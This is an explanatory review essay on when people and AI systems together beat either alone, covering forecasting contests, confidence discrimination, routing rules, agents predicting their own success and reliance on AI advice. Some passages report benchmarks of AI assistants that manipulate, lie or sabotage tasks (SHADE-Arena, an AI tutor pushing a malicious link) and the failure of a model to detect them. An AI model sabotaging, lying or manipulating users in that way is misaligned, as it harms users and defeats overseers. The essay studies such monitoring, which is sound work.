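Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has repeatedly compared professional forecasters with AI programs, or bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) reports a statistical tie on questions from May to August 2026, with a team of ten professionals leading a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but a year before that the professionals led by 20 points.

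The human side of this comparison was much stronger than in the studies of online raters because it pooled the forecasts of ten professionals. A single professional might do worse than the team, just as individual raters did worse than majority votes. As when clinicians and formulas tied, people might still correct some of the bots' errors.

### Why the ranking changes

Some of these gaps come from access to information rather than ability. Doctors improved by 14 points when they could use textbooks and the web. On FACTS Search, people scored 80.4%, while Qwen3.5-9B, apparently without a search tool, scored 7.9%. Sonnet and Gemini, which could search, scored 81.2% and 89.2%. Qwen3.5-9B is also much smaller than those two models, so search may not explain the whole difference.

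A developer can quickly close a gap in information by giving the AI access to the missing source. For example, a language model could read the allegations that the Colorado child protection tool lacked. The gap is harder to close when the information is not recorded anywhere, such as how a patient looks or what someone said on the way out of a meeting.

People and AI still differ in skill when they have the same material. In QuALITY, GPT-5-mini and the raters saw the same stories, but the model was better at finding exact details. The raters in Hidden Agenda could recognise manipulation because they knew from experience how people try to win trust. Qwen3.5-9B's score on the same conversations suggests that this kind of human advantage may not last.

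AI gets more practice during training on tasks where software can check the answer automatically, as it can for many problems in mathematics and programming. A developer can have a model attempt huge numbers of these problems and reward it for right answers. This is much harder for a business strategy or a piece of advice, because there may be no agreed answer to check against. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

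The comparisons above only partly fit this contrast. GPT-5-mini's largest leads were on puzzles and science questions with definite answers, but those are also the questions for which lay raters had the least training. Attune is closer to an open-ended task, since judges had to say which of two replies a user preferred. People scored 46.1%, Gemini 48.8% and Sonnet 53.4%, all near the 50% expected from guessing. Judges did not see the earlier conversation, so missing context may explain part of the difficulty.

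Like AI, people need feedback to improve, and they often get little, so a low score for AI on open-ended work would not mean that people do it well. A professional forecaster eventually learns the outcome of every question, but a bail judge never finds out whether a detained defendant would have returned to court. Accuracy comparisons leave out most open-ended tasks because researchers need an answer key to score the answers. The evidence therefore covers mainly the tasks on which AI has had the best opportunity to learn.

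Research comparing people with AI can also leave out tasks that AI has already mastered. Shi and colleagues rejected tests that were nearly solved, including one of finding hidden flaws in computer code, on which a model scored 95.8%, and one of detecting cheating, on which a model scored 96%. A new comparison may therefore look close even if AI already outperforms people on many other tasks.

The forecasting results show how quickly a ranking can go out of date. In spring 2025, a team of professionals had a 20-point lead over the bots, which was a reason to trust their own forecast when the two disagreed. A year later, their average record gave them almost no reason to do so.

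## Whether an AI's confidence shows where it is wrong

When a person and an AI have nearly the same average accuracy, as the forecasters and the bots now do, choosing between their answers requires information about the individual case. The AI's confidence can provide that information if it has good discrimination, meaning that it is usually higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

### Why a less accurate AI can be the better partner

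Li and Steyvers worked out how much discrimination is worth. In their model, a person and an AI answer the same question, and the person then keeps their own answer or takes the AI's. The person is right with the same probability h on every question. The AI is right with probability a, and its confidence varies. On a log-odds scale, its confidence scores for right answers form one bell curve, and its scores for wrong answers form another of the same width but lower on the scale. If d is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations, then

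AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Identical curves (d = 0) give an AUROC of 0.5, and a distance of 3.3 gives 0.99.

The person does best by keeping their own answer when the AI's confidence is below the crossing point and taking the AI's answer otherwise. The pair's accuracy is then

a × (share of the AI's right answers above the crossing point) + h × (share of all questions below it)

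A fraction Φ(r) of the AI's right answers and a fraction Φ(r + d) of its wrong answers fall below the crossing point. Here r = [logit(h) − logit(a)] / d − d/2, and logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p).

Suppose the person and the AI are each right on 55 of 100 questions, and the AI's AUROC is 0.99. The AI's confidence is above the crossing point on about 52 of its 55 right answers and 2 of its 45 errors. The person takes the AI's answer on those 54 questions and gets 52 right. On the other 46, the person uses their own answer and gets about 25 right, for a total of about 77. If the AI were instead right on 66 questions but had an AUROC of 0.5, its confidence would not help separate its right answers from its errors. The person could then do no better than follow it every time and get 66 right, about 11 fewer than with the less accurate AI.

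Li and Steyvers tested this with 110 people, who watched three-second animations of coloured dots and named the commonest colour. Each person answered, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their mind. The researchers had fixed the accuracy and AUROC of the five AI assistants in advance. The predictions in this table come from putting the participants' average unaided accuracy, 55%, into the formula:

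| AI's accuracy | AI's AUROC | People before advice | People after advice | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 77% |

People with the least accurate AI did as well as anyone, and clearly better than those whose AI was right 66% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.89 or lower.

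The experiment suited the model in two ways. Every animation had 150 dots of one colour and 100 of each of the other three, so the displays that the AI got wrong were not especially hard. In most real tasks, people do worse on the questions that the AI gets wrong, which makes discrimination less valuable. Participants also saw the right answer after each of 100 trials, so they could learn what the AI's confidence meant. Most AI users rarely get such feedback.

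The choice between accuracy and discrimination may also be less common than the model suggests. Li and Steyvers compared 102 versions of older open language models on a reading comprehension test and found a correlation of 0.84 between accuracy and AUROC. The more accurate models usually discriminated better, although three versions of Meta's Llama combined low accuracy with a high AUROC.

### What routing gained in practice

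Real AI systems' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones much less well than the best assistants' confidence did in the dot experiment. Shi and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.73 for Claude Sonnet's stated confidence and 0.68 for Gemini's. Agreement among the human raters predicted whether they were right less well, with an AUROC of 0.64.

Xu and colleagues' reported gain, from 68.9% to 69.3%, amounts to about four more right answers on 952 test questions. They estimate that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the true effect could be a modest gain, nothing or a slight loss. They had planned for a gain of 1.6 points, the size seen in the fact-checking experiment, and calculated that detecting it would require 1,500 questions. Their rules also left between 93% and 99% of the questions to the AI, so there was little room to raise or lower accuracy.

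The model's confidence was least useful for showing where it was wrong when the task was detecting deception. Xu and colleagues tried 39 measures of confidence on the 306 questions about manipulative, lying or sabotaging AI assistants, and none had an AUROC above about 0.52. Most of the failure came from SHADE-Arena, the set of transcripts of agents that might be sabotaging their tasks. GPT-5-mini was wrong on about 40% of these transcripts and just as confident when wrong as when right. Many of the 39 measures require the model's separate answers, which the researchers had for only 30 of the 306 questions. The evidence is firmest for the model's overall confidence figure, which they had for all 306 questions and which had an AUROC of 0.51.

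In Shi and colleagues' study, routing averaged 0.3 points below the better of the person and the AI, even though they reported whichever routing rule did best on the test questions for each of their 260 combinations. But matching the better of the two is a demanding standard, because nobody knows beforehand whether the person or the AI will do better on a given dataset. Three rules based on how often Sonnet repeated its answer raised accuracy to about 68%, compared with 67.0% when Sonnet was used for all 3,163 test questions. A perfect selector would have reached 79.1%, so the rules achieved about one point of a possible twelve.

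### Why better calibration does not find more errors

Suppose an AI's answers at 95%, 90% and 85% confidence are right 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, and a developer relabels them with the true figures. If people are right on 65% of these questions, the new labels show that people should answer only the questions in the lowest group. But the developer could have sent people the same questions without relabeling, by using the same past results to set a threshold between 85% and 90% on the old scale. One in five answers in the top group is still wrong, and relabeling doesn't separate these from the right answers because every answer in the group has the same label.

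Rescaling is useful in rules that compare the AI's confidence with a person's, because the two need a common scale. Even then, Shi and colleagues found that a statistical model combining both figures was not consistently better than taking the more confident answer.

Calibration can also look better than it is when researchers test many kinds of question together. After Shi and colleagues rescaled confidence across all their datasets at once, the average gap between confidence and success fell to between 4 and 9 points, but within individual datasets it was still 14 to 18 points. The combined gap was smaller because confidence that was too high on one dataset cancelled out confidence that was too low on another. A court or clinic that deals with one kind of case would face the larger gap.

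Mixing datasets also inflates AUROC. Suppose an AI gives 90% confidence to all 100 questions in an easy set and gets 90 right. It gives 20% to all 100 questions in a hard set and gets 20 right. Within each set, right and wrong answers have the same confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5. Over all 200 questions it is 0.85, because most right answers come from the easy set. A routing rule could use this confidence only to assign whole sets of questions to people or to the AI. Some of the rules that Shi and colleagues tested came close to this. One always chose Gemini's answer, and another, built for the small model Qwen3.5-9B, chose people on 96% of the household-robot tasks. Xu and colleagues measured an AUROC of about 0.81 on 191 questions from eight datasets, and mixing datasets may have inflated that figure too.

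Counting repeated answers also cannot reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. On the unsafe household tasks, people were right in 39 cases where Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times and therefore had the highest possible confidence. In the three datasets on household safety, lying and sabotage, people could have corrected many of the AI's errors, but routing by repeated answers and routing by the content of the question both missed the same 59% of these corrections. In the other five datasets, only 3% or 4% of the corrections were missed by both methods.

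Qwen3.5-9B gave five identical answers on 62% of the SHADE-Arena questions, and its consistency predicted whether it was right with an AUROC of only 0.56. But someone who knew whether four of its answers to a question were right could predict whether the fifth was right with an AUROC of 0.90, so its errors were far from random. Shi and colleagues trained a separate estimator to predict whether an answer was right from the question and the model's reasoning and answer, and it reached an AUROC of 0.67. The near-zero discrimination that Xu and colleagues found on deception may therefore be a weakness of their model and measures rather than a permanent feature of the task.

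Even a measure that found the AI's errors would not show whether a person could correct them. When no more than three of Sonnet's five answers agreed, people were right in 33 of the disagreements on cultural questions and Sonnet was right in 17. On reasoning puzzles, Sonnet was right in 17 and people in 11. Shi and colleagues also trained an estimator to predict whether a person would be right, but its AUROC was only 0.61, where 0.5 is chance.

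### Why fact-checking did better

In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, the AI's confidence was not unusually good at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. The published results imply an AUROC of about 0.68 if confidence is counted only as above or below the study's threshold. But all 1,918 items were the same kind of question, so the AI did not reach this figure by being more confident on an easy dataset than on a hard one.

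Fact-checking also depends on searching for evidence. The fact-checking AI ran new searches for each verdict, so when good evidence was hard to find, it probably found different pages on different runs and reached different verdicts. A person who received the doubtful sentence could then search again and find better evidence. When an AI checks a transcript for sabotage, it reads the same text on every run and may misread it the same way each time, and a person usually has nothing more to consult.

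Other results on factual questions fit this explanation. In Xu and colleagues' study, routing raised accuracy on the FACTS Search questions from 86.7% to 88.3%, the study's largest gain from unaided people on any dataset. On the 20 test questions of this kind with the lowest AI confidence, people were right on nine and the AI on six, but 20 questions are too few to prove much. In Shi and colleagues' study, routing raised accuracy on such questions from 81.2% to 86.2% with Sonnet, but only from 89.2% to 89.6% with Gemini. Gemini was more accurate to begin with, so it left people less to correct. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 4% of the questions with Gemini, compared with 10% with Sonnet.

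### Whether agents can predict their own success

An agent that repairs software makes many decisions before it produces anything a person can check, so the useful figure is the probability that the whole attempt will succeed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents estimate this probability in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. Agents built on three leading models attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes averaging 107 lines across four files. Other agents built on the same models estimated the chance of success.

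| Model | Success predicted after the work | Actual success | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work | AUROC after a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models were far too optimistic. After an ordinary review, the estimating agents gave 72% of the failed repairs at least a 70% chance of being right, so a company that accepted every repair rated 70% or higher would accept most of the faulty ones.

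The estimates made before the work used only the task description and the existing code. They distinguished successful repairs from failed ones slightly better than the later estimates, which also took account of the finished repair. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair is falsely reassuring. In one task, involving a web browser's dark mode, the early estimate was 45% because the agent did not know the exact name of a setting. After the agent reviewed a neat repair, the estimate rose to 82%, but the repair failed.

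This comparison is uncertain because each model had only 22 to 35 successes. For Claude, the 95% interval for AUROC runs from 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and from 0.42 to 0.67 after it. The same pattern in all three models suggests that agents judge better with less information, but the study does not establish this. Most of the estimates may have been no better than chance.

Kaddour and colleagues also asked the agents to estimate their chance of success a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through each attempt. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 37% and then to 17%, below its actual success rate of 27%. GPT's fell from 67% to 47%. The estimates fell for successful and failed attempts alike, and Claude's fell slightly more for the successful ones. A supervisor who stopped an agent because its confidence was dropping would have stopped attempts that were going to succeed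 as readily as those that were going to fail. Gemini was a partial exception, because its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 during the work.

The researchers then told the reviewing agents to look for bugs before giving an estimate. In one case, an agent doing an ordinary review gave a one-line repair an 85% chance of success. The agent that searched for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new information, and it gave the repair a 25% chance. The repair failed. Across all the tasks, searching for bugs reduced the average gap between estimates and results from 42 to 30 points for GPT and from 37 to 24 for Claude. It raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

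Searching for bugs lowered GPT's estimates by 11 points on successful repairs and 12 points on failed ones. The search lowered its confidence overall without helping it identify the faulty repairs, and rescaling its ordinary estimates would have corrected its overconfidence better. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points on successful repairs and 16 on failed ones, and Gemini's fell by 5 and 18. An agent that finds real faults should show larger drops on failed repairs, as these two did, but with so few tasks, the difference could be due to chance in both cases.

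These were leading models at the start of 2026, and newer agents may complete more of the tasks. A higher success rate would shrink the gap between predicted and actual success even if the estimates were no better at showing which repairs to check.

### Training an agent to foresee failure

Better self-assessment might come from training. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on household tasks, adventure games and online shopping, all carried out in text. At every step, the agent wrote its next action and its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed. Once the attempt was over, the training software rewarded the confidence given at each step:

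reward = 1 − (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so an agent earns the highest average reward by giving the true probability of success. If an attempt has a 20% chance of success, an agent that gives a confidence of 20% earns 0.84 on average, and one that gives 90% earns 0.35.

On the household tasks, training raised the AUROC over the first three steps from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the version of the reward. The agent still completed about 20% of the tasks. The average gap between confidence and success fell from 42 points to 12 or less, but much of this came from the agent becoming less confident overall. Its average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%.

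Hathidara then asked what the agent had learned. Confidence can separate successful attempts from failed ones because some tasks are easier, because a long attempt has probably failed, or because the agent detects how the current attempt is going. In recordings of earlier attempts, a formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86, which was better than the trained agent's own confidence in two of the three settings.

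Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task to isolate the agent's judgement of the attempt itself. On the household tasks, the AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, with no detectable improvement. Only 7 to 13 tasks had both successful and failed attempts before and after training, so a modest improvement could have gone undetected. In the adventure games, the AUROC rose after training by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, but it did not rise over the whole attempt.

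The trained agent's confidence therefore identified, from the first step, many of the household tasks it would fail, but it mostly did not distinguish good attempts from bad ones. This may help someone decide whether to give the agent a task, but it is less useful to a supervisor deciding whether to interrupt the work. Qwen2.5-7B is also much weaker than the leading models of 2026, which might learn more from the same training.

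### Why two calibrated judges can mislead

Even if the AI and the person both give perfectly calibrated probabilities, following whoever is more confident can be less accurate than following either one alone. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2025) proves a more general result for yes/no questions. It covers any fixed rule that turns the judges' probabilities into a single answer. Unless the rule always follows the same judge, there is some task on which it is less accurate than every judge. The only exception the rule can make is when a judge is completely certain.

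A small example shows how this can happen. A doctor and an AI each estimate the chance that a patient is ill, for 100 patients at North Hospital and 100 at South Hospital:

| Doctor's estimate | AI's estimate | Patients at each hospital | Ill at North | Ill at South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 40% | 80% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 80% | 80% | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| 40% | 40% | 40 | 20 | 10 |

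At both hospitals, the doctor estimates an 80% chance of illness for 50 patients, of whom 40 are ill, and a 40% chance for the other 50, of whom 20 are ill. The same is true of the AI, so both are perfectly calibrated, and each judges 70 of the 100 patients correctly. An estimate of 40% means 60% confidence that the patient is well, so when the two disagree, the one who says "ill" is always more confident. Following the more confident judge gives 80 right answers at South but 60 at North, where either the doctor or the AI would have done better alone. The estimates are identical at the two hospitals, so nobody could tell from them at which hospital to follow the more confident judge.

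The exception for certainty is safe because a calibrated judge who says 100% is always right. A confidence of 95% is not enough, because the 5 errors in 100 such answers could be exactly the cases in which the other judge disagrees. Peng and colleagues give the example of sports where officials leave line or offside calls to a machine when it is certain.

The theorem shows that bad cases exist, not that they are common. It also concerns rules that people choose without knowing how the two sets of estimates are related. At North, a record of the 20 disagreements and their outcomes would show that the more confident judge was usually wrong. Peng and colleagues conclude that guarantees require such joint records or independent judgements. Both Xu and colleagues and Shi and colleagues fitted most of their rules to joint records, so the theorem does not explain their small gains. Weak discrimination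 and overlapping errors are better explanations.

### How overlapping errors limit the gain

Even perfect discrimination cannot help on a question that both the person and the AI get wrong. Shi and colleagues give a formula for how much this overlap costs. Written in terms of the error correlation ρ, for an AI at least as accurate as the person, it becomes

largest possible gain over the AI = h(1 − a) − ρ√[a(1 − a)h(1 − h)]

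The first term is how often only the person would be right if their errors were independent, and the second is the amount lost to overlap. For a person who is right 80% of the time, the limits are:

| AI's accuracy | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.2 | Correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 points | 12.8 points | 9.6 points |
| 90% | 8 points | 5.6 points | 3.2 points |
| 95% | 4 points | 2.3 points | 0.5 points |
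| 99% | 0.8 points | 0 points | Not possible |

As the AI improves, a smaller overlap between its errors and the person's is enough to remove the whole gain. If the AI is right 99% of the time, a correlation of 0.2 means the person is wrong in almost every case where the AI is wrong. A real routing rule with an AUROC of 0.7 would fall well short of these limits.

### When the cases change

An AI that is calibrated on one mix of cases may not be calibrated on another. Suppose an AI reports 80% confidence in its answers on 300 loan applications. It is right on 190 of the 200 routine ones and 50 of the 100 unusual ones, or 80% overall. A year later, it reports the same confidence on another 300 applications, but 100 are routine and 200 are unusual. If it is as accurate as before on each type, it is now right on only 195 of them, or 65%. A person who is right on 70% of both types should leave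 these applications to the AI in the first year and take them over in the second, but the AI's stated confidence is 80% in both years.

Routing rules can fail in the same way when an institution applies them to a new task. Shi and colleagues fitted thresholds on six datasets and tested them on two others. On one of these, CulturalBench, people scored 71.0% and Gemini 67.0%. With the fitted threshold, Gemini still answered nearly every question, and accuracy was 67.6%. Taking whichever answer had more agreement behind it required no fitting and gave 70.0%. Sonnet's threshold transferred better, raising accuracy on CulturalBench from 72.8% to 74.1%.

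An institution can detect such a change only by checking the outcomes of recent cases. If people review only the cases where the AI has low confidence, they will miss a rise in its confident errors, so the institution also needs to send them a random sample of the cases above the threshold.

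## Whether people can tell when to override

A person who reviews an AI's work usually sees its answer before giving their own. To improve on the AI, they have to reject its wrong answers without rejecting too many of its right ones. In the mid-Atlantic bail study, only a small minority of judges managed this.

The task gets harder as the AI improves. Let a be the AI's accuracy, r the share of its errors that the person corrects, and s the share of its right answers that the person replaces with wrong ones. Then

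change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × s

Suppose a person changes 5% of the AI's right answers to wrong ones. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the person has to correct more than 20% of its errors to improve on its accuracy. If it is right 90% of the time, they have to correct more than 45%, and if it is right 95% of the time, more than 95%. If it is right 99% of the time, even correcting every error would not make up for the right answers lost.

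### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

To combine results on different scales, the researchers used Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. A positive figure in this table means that people with AI did better than the comparison:

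| People with AI compared with | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where people were stronger | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI therefore usually helped people, but when it was more accurate than they were, it would have done better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments that shows both patterns, using the same design and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each task. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI's own accuracy. When classifying photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. If people's errors had been independent of the AI's, always choosing the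 correct answer when either had it would have given about 88% accuracy on the reviews and 95% on the birds. People with the AI came much closer to that limit on the birds, the task they were better at.

The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but the pattern could also arise if people favour their own answers. For example, someone might adopt the AI's answer in half of the cases where only the AI is right, and in a fifth of the cases where only they are right. In the worked example of 100 cases, where the AI scores 80 and the person 70, they would get 60 + 10 + 8 = 78 right, two fewer than the AI alone. If the person scored 80 and the AI 70, the same habits would give 60 + 5 + 16 = 81, one more than the person alone, even though the person is no better at telling right advice from wrong.

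Neither showing the AI's confidence nor showing an explanation made a significant difference to whether a person and an AI together did better than the better of the two alone. But this comparison doesn't account for how well the AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

Most of the results came from tasks with a fixed set of possible answers, where the average loss was 0.27. On tasks that involved creating something, such as text or an image, the average gain was 0.19, but with only 34 results this could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to share, because a person can supply the idea and leave routine parts to the AI. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then had to choose between their answers.

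The results varied widely between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace. The experiments also predate the leading models of 2026. As AI becomes more accurate than people on more tasks, more tasks will resemble those where involving people lowered accuracy.

### Learning from outcomes

People might do better if they could learn when the AI tends to be wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that most gave participants little chance to learn. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice beforehand, and never revealed the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 papers gave any participants the right answer after each case.

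When participants received this feedback, people working with AI did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), but without it they did slightly worse (−0.17). When the AI also explained its answers, the difference widened to a gain of 0.30 with feedback and a loss of 0.31 without it. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn how reliable the AI is from the outcomes.

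This evidence is suggestive at best. None of the studies compared feedback with no feedback in the same experiment, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Only 24 results came from participants who had both explanations and feedback, and the gain of 0.30 could be due to chance. But the idea fits Li and Steyvers's experiment with coloured dots, in which participants saw the right answer after every trial and made good use of the AI's confidence.

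People do not always learn from the outcomes they see. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments with physicians and an AI that wrongly classified fictitious patients as more or less sensitive to a treatment. The physicians generally trusted the classifications and struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted them. In the second experiment, they failed to notice that the treatment did not work for either type of patient.

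Treatment outcomes are harder to learn from than an answer key. A patient may recover without treatment, so a doctor has to compare recovery rates with and without it. With an AI's label, the doctor starts that comparison already expecting a result.

### Showing people the AI's work

An institution that can't provide feedback can still choose which parts of the AI's work to show. Jain and colleagues tested this choice in their fact-checking experiment, where one group of raters worked without help and nine other groups saw different parts of the AI's output. The results below cover the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower.

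On questions where GPT-5-mini had low confidence, Xu and colleagues showed people its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. Shi and colleagues tried two kinds of help across their eight datasets. In the first, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet in random order, with reasons for each. In the second, Gemini split the question into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident about, and raters could change them.

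The table separates the questions that the AI got right from those it got wrong. Figures marked "about" are calculations from the published results.

| Study | Help | People's accuracy where the AI was right | People's accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | None | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| | Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| | Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% |
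| Xu and colleagues | None | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| | Two candidate answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Shi and colleagues, with Sonnet | None | about 76% | 36.7% |
| | Up to three candidate answers | about 84% | 20.6% |
| Shi and colleagues, with Gemini | None | about 78% | 36.2% |
| | Subtasks with suggested answers | about 89% | 21.8% |

Every kind of help in the table made people more accurate on the questions the AI got right. The important difference is in the last column, which covers the questions the AI got wrong, because a person can improve on the AI only on those questions.

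In Jain and colleagues' experiment, showing raters the search results and quotations raised their accuracy where the AI was right without lowering it where the AI was wrong. No other kind of help in the experiment did this. Raters' overall accuracy on the doubtful sentences rose from 67.3% to 73.3%. The AI may have found a useful page even when it drew the wrong conclusion from it, and raters who saw only the quotations still had to reach their own conclusion.

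Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy more where the AI was right but lowered it a lot where the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy was 69.8%, not significantly better than with no help. The raters followed the AI too often even though they had read several warnings that the information could be misleading. Telling them that the AI had low confidence did not solve the problem, because raters who saw only its verdict and confidence also followed it too often. Raters still over-relied on the AI when offered a bonus for accuracy.

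Another version showed raters one argument that the sentence was accurate and one that it was not. Raters with this help did no worse where the AI was wrong, but they did no better where it was right. They may have ignored the arguments, which were twice as long as the help in any other version.

When Jain and colleagues repeated their routing with raters who saw the quotations, accuracy reached 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the raters had no help. Some of this gain may have come from practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again.

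A later round of the experiment supports that suspicion. By then the raters were more practised, and the quotations gave them no significant benefit. Seeing the AI's full output made them less accurate than when they worked alone, reducing their odds of a right answer by about 27%, which is equivalent to accuracy falling from 74% to roughly 68%. Practised raters could probably find good evidence themselves, so the quotations added little, but a wrong verdict from the AI could still mislead them.

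### When help removes corrections

In Shi and colleagues' study, people's overall accuracy barely changed with candidate answers, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but the share of all items on which they were right and Sonnet was wrong fell from 12.7% without help to about 7.1% with it. Even if the correct answer were always chosen whenever the person or Sonnet had it, the gain over Sonnet alone would therefore be only about seven points instead of nearly thirteen. On detailed plans for unsafe household tasks, people's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with subtasks.

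Showing people alternative answers did not help them avoid the model's errors. When the model's first choice was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who picked one of the candidates chose the right one 11% of the time on Liars' Bench and 16% on Attune. Picking at random from three candidates would have been right a third of the time. The raters did not know which answer the model preferred, so they were not deferring to its ranking. Presumably the reasons given for the wrong answer were more persuasive than those for the right one.

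Part of the loss may come from weaknesses in the assistants rather than from people's trust in them. Neither assistant could search the web, although the versions of Sonnet and Gemini used for comparison could on the two factual datasets. On FACTS Search, people were 26.3 points less accurate when shown candidate answers. The researchers also caution that they compared groups of ratings and did not establish that the help caused the differences.

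Xu and colleagues found a milder problem. When the model's main answer was wrong, people's average accuracy rose by 5.3 points with its suggestions, though this change could be due to chance. Unaided people got only 19.3% of these questions right, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Xu and colleagues still describe their participants as over-relying on the model, because 61% adopted one of its suggestions when its main answer was wrong. The model's two suggested answers mostly failed to help people correct it, and on 15 of the 191 low-confidence questions they apparently changed the majority's answer from right to wrong.

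Help can also draw attention away from the question. Xu and colleagues also tried dividing questions into subtasks, and the final answer was wrong on every deception question in the test. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link, and the model divided the case into ten subtasks about gardening. None of them involved checking whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. On questions that needed several separate facts, the same method raised people's accuracy from 45% to 55%, because people could look up each fact independently.

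### Rejecting answers that are right

People can also trust an AI too little. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people judged whether written accounts of events such as surgery and car accidents were truthful. Each person read ten accounts and saw an AI's verdict on each. Both the AI's verdicts and the person's own judgements were given on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly truthful).

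The AI was fictitious. The researchers set its verdicts to be right 89% of the time for one group and 54% for the other, and told each group how accurate its AI was. Earlier research had found that ordinary people do little better than chance at detecting lies. By the disagreement formula, a person who is right half the time should expect the better AI to be right in 89% of their disagreements.

Participants nevertheless overrode many of the better AI's correct verdicts. The researchers scored how well judgements separated lies from truths, using the same kind of measure as AUROC. The better AI's verdicts scored 0.90 alone, but participants who saw them scored 0.76. Participants who saw the weaker AI's verdicts scored 0.57, which was not significantly different from the 0.54 those verdicts scored alone.

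Participants were especially reluctant to accept the AI's judgment that someone was lying. When the better AI judged an account to be a lie, their ratings were on average 17 points closer to the truthful end of the scale than its verdict. When it judged an account to be true, their ratings were only about 3 points closer to the deceptive end. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people normally assume others are honest and dislike making an accusation that might be false. People who thought they were better than the AI at detecting lies also tended to give ratings further from its verdicts.

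The finding that people resist confident verdicts is less secure. A confident verdict lies near the end of the scale, which leaves more room to depart from it. Someone who ignored the AI and always left the slider in the middle would be 5 points away from a verdict of −5 and 45 points away from one of −45. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the departures got larger with confidence for accusations but not for verdicts of truthfulness. With the better AI, however, the size of the departures did not differ significantly between confidence levels when the researchers combined both kinds of verdict.

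The researchers also assigned the fictitious AI's confidence at random, so it was unrelated to accuracy. Participants therefore lost nothing by giving confident verdicts no extra weight, but they were mistaken to reverse verdicts that were usually right.

Participants in Agarwal and colleagues' study also followed confident AI estimates too rarely. Warning people not to trust AI too much could make this error more common, while urging them to trust it more could worsen the over-reliance that Jain and colleagues found. People need a way to tell when to follow the AI and when to override it, which general advice about trust does not provide.

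### Doctors who see faulty advice

Professional knowledge might help people recognise bad advice, but the evidence from medicine is mixed. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictional cases, with the option of consulting ChatGPT's diagnostic suggestions. One group's suggestions contained deliberate, clinically significant errors, and that group scored significantly lower on reasoning.

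The course had covered how to evaluate AI output critically, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the paper on the trial. The physicians could also use other diagnostic resources and did not have to consult ChatGPT, although about 70% did. The researchers put errors into the advice for three of the six cases, so half of the advice was sound, which gave the physicians some reason to trust it.

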